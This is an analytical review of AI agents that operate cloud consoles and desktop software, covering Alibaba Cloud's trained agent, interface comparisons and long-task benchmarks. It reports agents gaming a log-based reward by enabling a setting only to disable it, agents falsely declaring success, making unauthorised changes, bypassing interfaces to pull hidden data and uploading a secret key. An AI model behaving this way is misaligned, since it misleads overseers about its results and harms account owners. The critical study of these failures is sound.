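Here π is the probability that the current model gives to an action, and ρ is π divided by the probability at the time of the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to make a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one update. The last term penalises departures from π_ref, the probability under the model after imitation.

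Rong and colleagues argue that missing resources would ruin this process by punishing good decisions, but the formula in step 3 suggests a narrower problem. If a missing server makes all 16 attempts fail, σ is zero and the system skips the task, which wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything false. Faults do harm when they affect only some attempts, such as a conflict in a shared account, because a sensible run then scores below a lucky one. The paper reports no training run without provisioning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

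The two judges are a weaker source of reward than the log. They did well on the team's own labelled runs, but agreement between them offers little protection against mistakes they both make. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use runs and found a shared tendency to accept runs in which the agent wrongly declared success. On a set of hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time. Two lenient judges would both reward an agent for stopping too early. It is also unclear how often training relied on the judges, although the 278-task test did not use them.

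Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 6.63 points (95% confidence interval 2.97 to 9.64), a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Progress was uneven during training, and the team kept the version from step 25 because it did best in validation.

Most of the gain came from greater reliability on tasks that the model could already complete sometimes. An average run completed about 18 more tasks than before, but the number completed at least once in three runs rose by only seven, from 202 to 209. Nine tasks went from failing every time to succeeding at least twice, so at least two others must have gone from occasional success to none. The team says there was no consistent regression, meaning that no task went from three successes to zero.

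### Turning a setting on in order to turn it off

In one test task, the agent was told to disable auto-renewal for a database that already had it turned off. Alibaba Cloud's *Auto-renewal* tells the user to open the renewal page, find the database on the "Auto-renewal" tab, click "Nonrenewal" and confirm. A database without auto-renewal appears on a different tab, so the user has nothing to disable.

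The model trained only by imitation did nothing and failed, because the log contained no request to disable auto-renewal. After reinforcement learning, the model enabled auto-renewal and then disabled it, which produced the expected event.

The corresponding API request is probably Alibaba Cloud's *ModifyInstanceAutoRenewalAttribute*, which has an AutoRenew parameter. If so, the successful run would produce one request with AutoRenew set to True and a later one with it set to False, and a rule that checked for False would pass the run.

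Rong and colleagues present this as humanlike reasoning about preconditions. They are right when the task is to check a help page, because nobody can test the steps for disabling a setting that is already off. But if a customer wants auto-renewal off, doing nothing would have been better. The agent gets credit for the act of disabling, even though the account ends in the same state either way.

The detour also carries some risk on a real account. Alibaba Cloud warns that a successful request to change the auto-renewal setting generates fees. Switching it on and off within minutes would probably cost nothing, because auto-renewal takes effect the day after someone enables it and Alibaba Cloud first tries to collect payment nine days before the database expires. But the agent is limited to 40 interactions for each documented sub-step. If it reached that limit after enabling auto-renewal and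 before disabling it, the database would stay set to renew at the customer's expense.

### How runs fail

Rong and colleagues read through failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Missing or unsuitable resources** made up the largest group. Examples include a server with the wrong specification or in the wrong state, and a daily backup that did not exist yet. Most of these failures recurred in all three runs.
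- **Interface failures** were mostly intermittent, and the same task usually succeeded in at least one other run. In some forms the choices in one dropdown depend on another, and the agent acted before the second had loaded. Pop-ups from the console's own AI assistant got in the way. Hidden validation rules left buttons greyed out, and some date pickers and file uploaders did not work with numbered labels.
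- **Wrong decisions** included stopping before the final confirmation, entering a wrong parameter, doing the reverse of the requested operation and getting lost between pages. The paper does not say how often these recurred.

The team suggests handling the interface failures by retrying or by waiting until the page is stable. This should help with slow dropdowns and pop-ups. It is less likely to help with a date picker that never receives a label, which will probably fail every time unless the agent finds another way to enter the date.

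The paper attributes the resource failures to gaps in the test environment and treats only the wrong decisions as the agent's real limit. It gives no counts, but the scores limit how many failures the environment can explain. Gemini completed 222 tasks at least once, so at most 56 were impossible for every model. The trained model failed 69 tasks in all three runs, so at least 13 of those were possible in the same environment.

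Whether a failure is attributed to the environment or the agent also depends on the job. When the aim is to check documentation, a missing backup is a fault in the test system. An engineer working on a ticket, however, is expected to notice that the backup does not exist, find out why and come back later, and an agent that cannot do this has failed at part of the work.

### Eight months of deployment

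From June 2025 to January 2026, Alibaba Cloud used the system to check more than 54,000 procedures, covering 151 products on its Chinese site and 123 on its international one. The system completed 76% of procedures end to end, at about 7 yuan each, and found 4,399 defects that product teams confirmed. It ran on proprietary frontier models, which the paper does not name for this period. The trained 32B model was still in a limited trial when the paper came out, so the 76% completion rate does not measure its performance.

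The deployed rate is higher than the benchmark scores probably mainly because of the choice of tasks. Hard procedures make up 73% of the benchmark, and the team picked them because production runs had often failed on them. The comparison is less certain because the team says that production can retry failed checks but does not say whether the 76% includes retries. If it does, the closest benchmark figure is Gemini's pass@3 score of 88.16% on everyday tasks, and the deployed system did worse than the test would suggest. If it does not, no published score is directly comparable, because the team breaks down only pass@3 scores by difficulty.

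The two figures may also measure different things. The benchmark includes only tasks with a decisive log event, while the deployment covered a much wider range of procedures. The paper does not explain how it judged success in the deployment or say which accounts were used. The shared-account arrangement averaged about 76% over ten products. Its similarity to the deployment figure may be a coincidence, or much of the deployment may have used shared accounts.

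The team expects the 32B model to save about 350,000 yuan, roughly the saving from one pass through the 54,000 procedures. At 4 million inspections a year, the model bill would be about 28 million yuan at the old price and 2.2 million at the new one. Speed could be a tighter limit than cost, because the system handles about 300 tasks an hour with more than 200 sandboxes, or roughly 2.6 million a year running continuously. Premium resources, such as servers with graphics processors, add further costs, as does rewriting the provisioning code when the company changes its APIs.

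### From disposable accounts to production accounts

Disposable accounts are a sensible choice for checking documentation, but they lack many of the difficulties of a production account. Each one holds little besides what the task requires, no one else is working in it, and the system wipes it afterwards. An agent that always picks the first server in a list will often be right when the list contains only one. In a company's real account, the same habit could shut down a server that customers are using.

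The scoring would not reliably reveal such damage, since the rules check only the requested change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this kind of error in 2,211 runs with 11 models on simulated email, calendar and ticket systems. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised. Excluding cases in which the model should have asked which item the user meant, the figure was 4.1%. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or had related records in another tool as when it stood alone. Cloud resources are linked in similar ways, but nobody has measured the rate on a console.

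The tasks are also easier to interpret than many real tickets, because a help page lists the steps in order, whereas a ticket may state only the result someone wants. The agent could ask for missing resources to be created. In a customer's account, creating them would cost the customer money, change the infrastructure and often require someone's approval.

Alibaba Cloud built the agent, runs the console and chose the tasks, so it has an interest in a good result. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that every production report on AI agents for cloud operations came from the operator that had built the agent, and that none had been independently replicated. Rong and colleagues have published their benchmark, training data and code, so outsiders could repeat the test if they can pay for a pool of accounts and the resources in them.

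*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of evidence for agents that run cloud services. On this scale, deployment shows that people use a system, but showing that outcomes improved requires a controlled comparison in production that also measures harm. Alibaba Cloud's use of its agent to check help pages meets the lower standard, and the company did not test the agent on customers' production accounts. Of the 22 systems the paper reviews, only two could change anything in the systems they managed, and neither had been through such a controlled comparison.

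## Clicking compared with commands and code

Alibaba Cloud's agent had to click because it checked instructions written for people who click. An agent that only has to change or inspect an account could use commands or code instead. In a 2025 comparison on Azure, clicking was much worse for creating resources and slightly better for monitoring. In 2026 tests of stronger models on business software, clicking and code had similar success rates, but clicking cost two to eight times as much.

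### The Azure comparison of 2025

Yang and colleagues built four agents to manage virtual servers on Azure. One wrote Python programs using Azure's SDK (software development kit, the provider's code libraries), one wrote shell scripts for the command line, and one wrote Terraform code. The fourth clicked through the portal, working from screenshots and the accessibility tree.

The provisioning tasks were to create one server, to create three on the same network, and to connect three to a load balancer. Each agent attempted each of these eight times, with varied prompts. The update tasks were to attach a disk, turn on boot diagnostics, and switch a server from standard to spot pricing. The five monitoring tasks included finding a server's status, its public address and the details of its disks.

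The table shows the success rate and the average number of steps. A step is one action, which could be a single click or writing a whole script.

| Interface | Provisioning | Updates | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2.0 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3.0 steps | 80%, 1.0 step |
| Terraform | 100%, 2.0 steps | 33%, 5.0 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
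| Clicking | 33%, 46.0 steps | 67%, 20.0 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

The clicking agent's 33% success rate on provisioning probably means it could do one of the three tasks, not that it had a one-in-three chance at each. Yang and colleagues report that it failed when it had to create several servers. They also counted any attempt longer than 100 steps as a failure. If one server took 46 steps, three would take about 138 at the same rate, so the limit alone may have made the larger tasks impossible.

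Long sequences of clicks are fragile. If each click has a 98% chance of being right and the agent cannot recover from a wrong one, it will complete a 46-click task only 39% of the time. A script for three servers is hardly longer than a script for one, and when the script fails, the command line returns an error that the agent can use to fix it.

Monitoring took fewer than three clicks on average, so there were few chances for such errors. The portal also has a diagram of how resources depend on each other, which the clicking agent could open in two steps. The command line and SDK don't provide this diagram. But there were only five monitoring tasks, so the difference between 100% and 80% is a single task.

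On updates, the clicking agent benefited from seeing the server's current settings on the page. The Terraform agent's 33% appears to come from the switch to spot pricing, the hardest of the three updates. For that switch, the agent only had to change one attribute, and Terraform handled the rebuilding. The other agents had to save a copy of the server themselves and failed at that step.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The clicking agent ran on GPT-4o, while the other three ran on Azure Copilot, a GPT-4-based assistant that Microsoft tuned for Azure. The test therefore compared models as well as interfaces. GPT-4o is also weak by current standards. With numbered labels, it completed little more than half as many GUIOpsBench tasks as GPT-5.2.

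### The same models in a browser and a terminal

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* by testing every interface with the same four models. They set 729 tasks on ServiceNow (IT requests and records), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (orders and accounts). The researchers work at ServiceNow, so they have an interest in one of the platforms, but they adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks designed for browser agents.

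The browser agent used Playwright, with accessibility trees and screenshots. The terminal agent wrote its own commands and scripts and sent requests to each platform's API. Programs then checked the resulting records. Costs are in US dollars per task.

| Model | Browser success | Browser cost | Terminal success | Terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 3.29 | 72.7% | 0.56 |
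| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 3.97 | 78.7% | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4% | 0.43 | 73.5% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 0.69 | 77.5% | 0.09 |

Only Gemini shows a clear difference in success. The browser costs more because the model has to process a large page description or screenshot at each turn.

The results varied by task and platform. On ServiceNow tasks that involved filling in a form to create a record, the terminal agent succeeded 89% of the time and the browser agent 67%, averaged over the four models. The terminal agent also used about a twelfth as many tokens. Much console work involves filling in forms, so this result is probably more relevant to cloud consoles than the overall average. On GitLab, however, the browser agent scored higher with every model, by 2 to 10 points.

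Smaller models did much worse in the browser. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, completed 25.0% of all tasks there and 46.1% through the terminal. A company that wants to run a cheap model therefore has more reason to use commands, unless it trains the model on its console, as Alibaba Cloud did.

Another agent was limited to a fixed set of ready-made tools and completed only 33% to 39% of tasks. ServiceNow's set had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something the set lacked. When Bechard and colleagues replaced these sets with one general tool that could send any API request, Sonnet completed 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 per task and Opus 79.2% at $0.25. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from access to the full API, and the terminal itself added little on these tasks.

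Most of the tasks needed only a few API calls on one platform, so they were simpler than many cloud jobs. The success checks tested only for the requested change. An audit of 2,911 terminal runs found that unintended changes were rare, but it did not cover the browser runs, so it cannot show which interface causes fewer unintended changes.

### When the commands are incomplete

Later comparisons used other software and tasks, and their results seem to conflict. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. The best clicking agent, which used GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

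The command-line agents had to use a supplied set of commands and could not write code to edit the files directly. Those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the test checked. After the researchers added missing commands, the success rate rose to 69.3%. They used the test's own checks to choose the additions, so this figure is an upper limit and not a fair score, but the increase does show that missing commands had caused failures. In a sample of 80 failed command-line runs, 93.8% involved a missing command or one that didn't work as documented.

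Wei and colleagues also found that clicking agents passed more often, on 343 desktop tasks that could be done either by clicking or with commands. Their command-line agent was faster, at 141 seconds per task against 288 and 622 for the two clicking agents. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a test on phones, every command-line agent beat every clicking agent, by 27 to 47 points. But the 45 tasks suited commands, and the clicking agents used models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, while one of the command-line agents used GPT-5.3 Codex.

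The gap nearly disappears when both interfaces offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software with matching buttons and text commands and ran the same model through both. The scores differed by at most four points, and clicking did better on two of the four kinds of task. The tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in images and video, so the results are weak evidence about cloud forms, but they suggest that clicking is no longer a large handicap in itself.

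So for a cloud account, much depends on how completely the API covers what the console can do. None of these newer comparisons used a cloud console.

### What engineers use

The strongest evidence for the console comes from ticket records. Huang and colleagues found that staff completed 89% of tickets entirely in graphical interfaces and used commands, APIs or a mixture for the other 11%. Most tickets were for operational changes (37.3%), configuration changes (32.3%) and software releases (23.8%).

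Jobs that a script already handles may never produce a ticket, so the 89% probably overstates the console's share of all changes. It is a better estimate of the console's share of the work still left to people.

Huang and colleagues also asked 20 engineers whether it was more necessary to automate routine console tasks or fault handling. Nine chose console tasks, nine considered both equally necessary, and two chose fault handling. The paper therefore states that 90% rated console tasks as at least as necessary. The question was about which work to automate, and an agent that did the same work through an API would meet the need just as well.

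Earlier surveys found that preferences depend on the job and on who answers:

- Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog (2019), in *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?*, surveyed 300 administrators about firewalls. Graphical interfaces were the choice of 60%, and the command line of 32%. Respondents favoured graphical interfaces for monitoring and inspecting rules, and the command line for bulk changes.
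- Coleman, Griswold and Mitchell (2022), in *Do Cloud Developers Prefer CLIs or Web Consoles?*, surveyed 60 developers who used Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. For creating, changing and deleting resources, 80% preferred the command line, as did 77% for debugging. For monitoring, 57% preferred a web console. Some respondents came from an interest group devoted to the Kubernetes command line, which probably raised its share.

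Huang and colleagues overstate the firewall survey's result when they cite it as evidence that 60% favour graphical interfaces for routine operations, "even among self-described command-line users". The survey covered only firewalls, and just seven of the 73 administrators who mainly used the command line preferred a graphical interface.

### Whether an agent has the same reasons to click

People may click through a console because it is the only way to do the task, because they want to check the result by eye, or because they are used to it. For an agent, some of these reasons apply much more than others.

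Agents, like people, can't use a command or API that the provider doesn't offer. Every change made in the console triggers a request to the provider's servers, but the provider may not publish that request for customers to use. Bechard and colleagues found a clear example in ServiceNow's Flow Designer, a drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows, which the public API does not cover.

They also found a function that only appeared to work through the API. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the terminal agent found an API endpoint that accepted its request to do this and returned a success code. Nothing changed, because the function depends on browser cookies. The terminal agent failed all of these tasks, while the browser agent completed 95% of them in a couple of clicks.

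The evidence for such gaps on cloud platforms is thinner, consisting mainly of the CloudFormation list and the Azure service-health dashboard. The CloudFormation list doesn't show that an API is missing. Yang and colleagues cite no source for the dashboard example, which conflicts with Microsoft's account of its portal. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the tickets in the 89% needed a function without an API.

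A person can spot a jump in a graph at a glance, but the agents in Bechard and colleagues' test were no more accurate when they could see the charts. On questions about dashboard charts, the browser agent was right 36% of the time and the terminal agent 39%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the browser agent used three times as many tokens. The terminal agent recalculated each figure from the underlying tables, which sometimes gave a slightly different number because of rounding. The browser agent had an advantage on GitLab when a page already displayed a total, such as each contributor's number of commits, but an API that returned the same total would remove that advantage.

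Huang and colleagues argue that a person can watch a change in the console and stop it. This is a fair point when the alternative is a single API call, but tools such as Terraform produce a plan of the intended changes before making any, and reading a plan is easier than watching 46 clicks.

Habit is a poor reason for an agent to use a graphical interface. Voronkov and colleagues found that some administrators preferred the firewall interface they had learned first. Others valued a graphical interface because they managed firewalls only occasionally and did not want to memorise commands. About three-quarters of respondents spent four hours a week or less on firewalls.

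Models seem to have less trouble remembering commands. When Bechard and colleagues gave terminal agents the platforms' official documentation, their overall success rate barely changed, going from 72.7% to 71.8% with Sonnet and from 78.7% to 79.2% with Opus. The agents apparently knew the APIs already or could work them out by trying requests. Documentation did help Sonnet on ERPNext, the least widely used of the three platforms. The large cloud providers have extensive public documentation, so models are likely to know their commands well.

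The ticket records are therefore good evidence of which jobs are worth automating, but weak evidence that an agent should do them by clicking.

### Choosing an interface

The command line or direct API requests are a better default than clicking for creating and changing resources, especially many at once, if the API supports the task. A program can also use a credential with fewer permissions than the engineer's own session. For simple status queries, commands work as well as the console and are usually cheaper.

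Infrastructure code is better for large groups of linked resources and for changes that require rebuilding a resource, because the tool works out the order of operations. It is a poor choice for monitoring. In the Azure comparison, the Terraform agent took eight steps to find disk details that the command-line agent retrieved in one.

The console is the better choice when a function has no published API or depends on the browser session, or when a page already shows an answer that would take many requests to reconstruct. It is also necessary for testing the console or its help pages.

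An agent can combine these interfaces, but having more of them does not guarantee better results. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an agent trained to use both the screen and a command line solved a net 41 more of 244 desktop tasks than it did with the screen alone. In Bechard and colleagues' test, agents without such training gained little or nothing. Opus completed 81.4% of tasks with a browser and a terminal and 79.9% with the browser alone, a difference within the margin of error. Sonnet did not improve. On ServiceNow, it made 82% of its calls in the browser despite instructions to prefer the terminal for data operations, and it sometimes used 30 to 50 calls to set a filter that the terminal agent could write in a few calls.

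Choosing the better interface for each task might raise completion rates. On ServiceNow, Sonnet's terminal agent solved 55 tasks that its browser agent did not, and missed 51 that the browser agent solved. An agent that always picked the right interface would have completed 89.1% of tasks, against about 73% for either interface alone. Running the same agent twice would also produce some of that gain, because results vary between runs.

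Mixing interfaces also creates a problem specific to cloud accounts, because Terraform keeps its own record of the resources it manages and a change made in the console leaves that record out of date. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, note that tools for repairing this drift act only after the record and the resources have diverged. An agent can safely use the console to view these resources, but it should change them through Terraform.

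## Longer tasks and repeated runs on other software

Tasks in GUIOpsBench average about ten steps, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the console studies. Tests on other software cover longer tasks and stronger models. On OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, the best agent completed 20.6% in June 2026. A newer model has since completed 41.7%, though the tasks and grading had changed. Agents also often fail a task that they completed on an earlier run.

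### Workflows that take an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets 108 tasks on a virtual desktop with ordinary applications and copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up employee details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain.

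Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, which test the final state of the desktop and websites. Programs do most of the checking, and AI judges account for 11.5% of the total score.

The table shows results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 turns per task. The first three models could send several actions per turn, and the other two sent one.

| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per task |
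|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |

Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per completed task and GPT-5.5 about $200, calculated by dividing each model's cost by its strict score. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with turn limits of 150, 300 and 500.

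The same models do far better on shorter tasks. Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.2% of Bechard and colleagues' business tasks in a browser, most of which needed only a few requests to one platform. In Alibaba Cloud's console test, GPT-5.5 scored 62% and Kimi K2.6 scored 61%, but on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks and Kimi completed five. Alibaba's agents had numbered labels, prepared accounts and written procedures, any of which could have narrowed the gap. Two models that score similarly on well-specified console tasks may therefore differ a lot on longer ones.

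Success also fell with task length in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task.

Agents also struggled with some short tasks. Of the tasks that a person could finish in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents (an average partial score below 30%) and only 11.1% were easy (above 70%). These percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, so they are rough. One problem was timing. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement kept moving around the page, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

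### How agents lose track

Yuan and colleagues found that agents could usually click and write code well enough, and that the agents failed more often because they lost track of what the task required.

In a purchase-order task, a manager posts budget limits and approved vendors in a chat channel. While the agent is working, new messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. Agents often stuck to their original plan after such messages arrived. Opus 4.7 missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new rows below.

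Agents also forgot constraints from the original instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. The paper attributes this to the agents' memory, which kept early details only in a compressed record of their own reasoning. The same error can occur in a cloud job when a choice on the first page, such as a network, has to match one on the fifth.

When information was missing, agents tended to guess. In one task, the agent must apply for a visa document, but the financial certificate on file shows $12,000 and the programme costs $18,000. A good agent stops and asks the simulated user, who can supply a new certificate. Weaker agents submitted the application without the new certificate. Only six of the 108 tasks tested this ability, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how often agents guess. Alibaba Cloud's trained model similarly tended to pick the first item in a list.

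The agents did little checking. In the expense task, an agent could read the rules, compare the bank charges and still submit a report with wrong fields. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of the agents' activity. The agents left most tasks unfinished, so this low figure probably doesn't mean that they made few errors. The lack of checking is worrying for console work, because the load-balancer job depended on opening a monitoring page after all the forms had gone through.

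Agents that got stuck sometimes bypassed the interface. Across 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, this happened in about 33% of tasks, and in about 14% the agent extracted application data that the page did not display. An agent that bypasses the page skips its previews and confirmation dialogs, although using an API is often sensible, as the comparisons with command-line agents showed. In another run, the agent uploaded a software project to GitLab with a secret key still in one of its files. A leaked cloud account key could give a stranger access to the company's servers.

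### Scores of newer models

The table shows the main published results for newer models on the benchmark, from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* list. A dash means the list has no strict score.

| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, on the subset of tasks that run offline |
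| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google, on the offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |

Progress since June has been fast. Opus 5 completed about 50% more tasks than Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's strict score is about twice that of Opus 4.8, but part of the increase may come from Anthropic's changes to the test. Most of these runs also used the benchmark's newer August release, which has different tasks and grading. Yuan and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one release.

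Companies ran many of these tests on their own models. Judging by the scores for Opus 5, this seems to affect results less than differences in set-up do. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark, measured a partial score only 2.3 points below Anthropic's. OpenAI, a competitor, listed 70.2% for Opus 5 on the offline subset.

A partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. An agent from Simular completed 28.25% of tasks with a partial score of 73.0%, while Muse Spark completed 32.0% with a partial score six points lower. The missing strict scores for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which would count only completed tasks, could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it distinguishes between them better, while the research organisation Epoch AI charts the strict score. The strict score is more useful for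 judging whether an agent can complete a ticket unaided, because someone has to find and finish whatever the agent leaves undone.

Newer agents are also faster. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of response time, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. The median task takes a person about 96 minutes.

Steel.dev lists no score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Both have results on another test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports nearly equal pass rates for GPT-6.2 Astra (47.5%), Fable 5.2 (46.9%) and Alibaba's Qwen 4 (46.7%).

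### How closely these tests resemble a console

Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents use real software on Windows and Linux through the screen and a terminal, and graders compare the agents' output files with hidden reference answers. Yuan and colleagues point out that only 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. A model can therefore score well mostly by writing code, so the pass rates are a weak measure of how accurately it clicks through forms.

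OSWorld 2.0 is closer to cloud console work because it focuses on graphical interfaces. It includes a copy of the AWS console, but only two of the 108 tasks require it. Many of the others involve video editing, slides or 3D design, which have little in common with managing servers.

Hidden state is the strongest similarity to cloud consoles. Agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to infer unstated information, keep many items consistent, choose between conflicting sources or react to changes during the work. An engineer does all four when tracing a failed health check to a firewall rule on another page.

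A real cloud account is harder in other ways, because it has delays, quotas and conflicting changes. The researchers can reset each copied website to a known state and score it from a single structured record. But a console ticket often takes much less than 1.6 hours, and the load-balancer job took an engineer 15 minutes. The OSWorld 2.0 scores are therefore better evidence about multi-stage projects, such as moving a service to a new network, than about routine tickets.

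### Why an agent fails a task it has already completed

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. An agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

The researchers considered three causes of this inconsistency: chance during execution, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run. They changed one at a time and measured the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

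To reduce randomness, they made three smaller models always choose their most probable output. The share rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Always choosing the most probable output can make an agent repeat a bad run as well as a good one, and it can't remove variation in the software. Even cosmetic changes to the screen made Claude less consistent.

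To reduce ambiguity, they rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring program would check. In other trials, they kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries, telling the agent either just that it had failed or also what was wrong. The table gives percentages, and its last four columns show tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

| Model | Single run | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries, told what was wrong |
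|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 49.6 | 63.4 |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude about as much as several retries did. Retries helped Kimi much more than clearer instructions did, so ambiguity was probably not its main problem. Feedback on what was wrong gave the best results for all three.

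These gains are probably larger than a company could expect. The rewritten instructions and the feedback both drew on the scoring program, which defines the correct result exactly. Someone who writes a ticket often has only a rough idea of the result, and nobody may be available to explain a failure within minutes. Still, the experiment supports putting the network, the port and the expected health status in the ticket, since an agent would otherwise have to guess them.

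The evidence that plans help is weaker. The researchers started with the clearer instructions, extracted a plan from each task's earlier runs, and had the agent follow it. After two rounds, GPT-5's share rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round, then rose to 66.2%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that variation between plans is a key cause of unreliability. But the plans in their study may have helped because they contained lessons from earlier attempts. When the smaller models wrote a plan without any experience of the task and reused it on every run, Qwen was no more consistent than with ordinary sampling, UI-TARS improved slightly, and OpenCUA improved by about six points. Reusing a plan seems worthwhile mainly when someone has already found that it works. On a console, a tested procedure could serve as that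 plan as long as the pages match it.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Small error rates can add up over a long task. In Alibaba Cloud's test of single steps, Gemini was right 95.25% of the time. If errors were independent and every error ended the run, the chance of completing a task of *n* steps would be 0.9525ⁿ:

- over 10 steps, 0.9525¹⁰ ≈ 0.61, or 61%
- over 20 steps, 0.9525²⁰ ≈ 0.38, or 38%

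Alibaba Cloud's other results show that real runs do not follow this formula. Before training, the 32B model was right on 83.00% of single steps. The formula would give it a 16% chance of completing ten steps, but it completed 43.28% of whole tasks. Applied to each model's step accuracy and task score, the formula implies an average task length of 4.5 steps for the untrained model, 7.5 for the same model after imitation learning, and 8.7 for Gemini. All three attempted the same tasks, so these lengths should have been roughly the same.

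One reason is that many errors do no lasting harm. An agent that clicks blank space can look at the next screenshot and try again. If Gemini recovered from half of its errors, 2.375% of steps would cause the task to fail, and its chance of completing 20 steps would rise from 38% to 62%.

Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 90.5% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 95.25%. If each task takes 20 steps, the agent completes all of the easy tasks but only about 14% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. A single control that the agent can't operate has this effect, because it blocks every task that needs it without affecting the others.

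Other departures from the formula make long tasks harder. A wrong choice early in a task can cause several later errors, as when an agent creates a server in the wrong network and then cannot find it in the load balancer's list. A test of single steps may miss such situations, because an agent usually gets into them through its own mistakes. It also doesn't measure whether the agent still remembers a naming rule 200 steps later. Step accuracy is useful for finding a model's weak spots, but a company that wants to know how often an agent completes a job has to test the whole job.

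### How many tasks succeed every time

Alibaba Cloud reported a pass@1 of 63.52% and a pass@3 of 75.18% for its trained model. Together, these figures limit the possible range for the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs, but they don't give the exact share.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of tasks that succeeded in exactly one, two and three runs. Pass@3 counts every task with at least one success:

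a + b + c = 0.7518

Pass@1 is the average success rate of the three runs, so

(a + 2b + 3c) / 3 = 0.6352, or a + 2b + 3c = 1.9056.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

b + 2c = 1.1538.

The value of *c* is highest, at 1.1538 / 2 ≈ 0.577, if no task succeeded exactly twice (b = 0). It is lowest if no task succeeded exactly once (a = 0). In that case b + c = 0.7518, and subtracting this from b + 2c = 1.1538 gives c = 0.402. So between 40% and 58% of the tasks, or roughly 112 to 160 of the 278, succeeded in all three runs.

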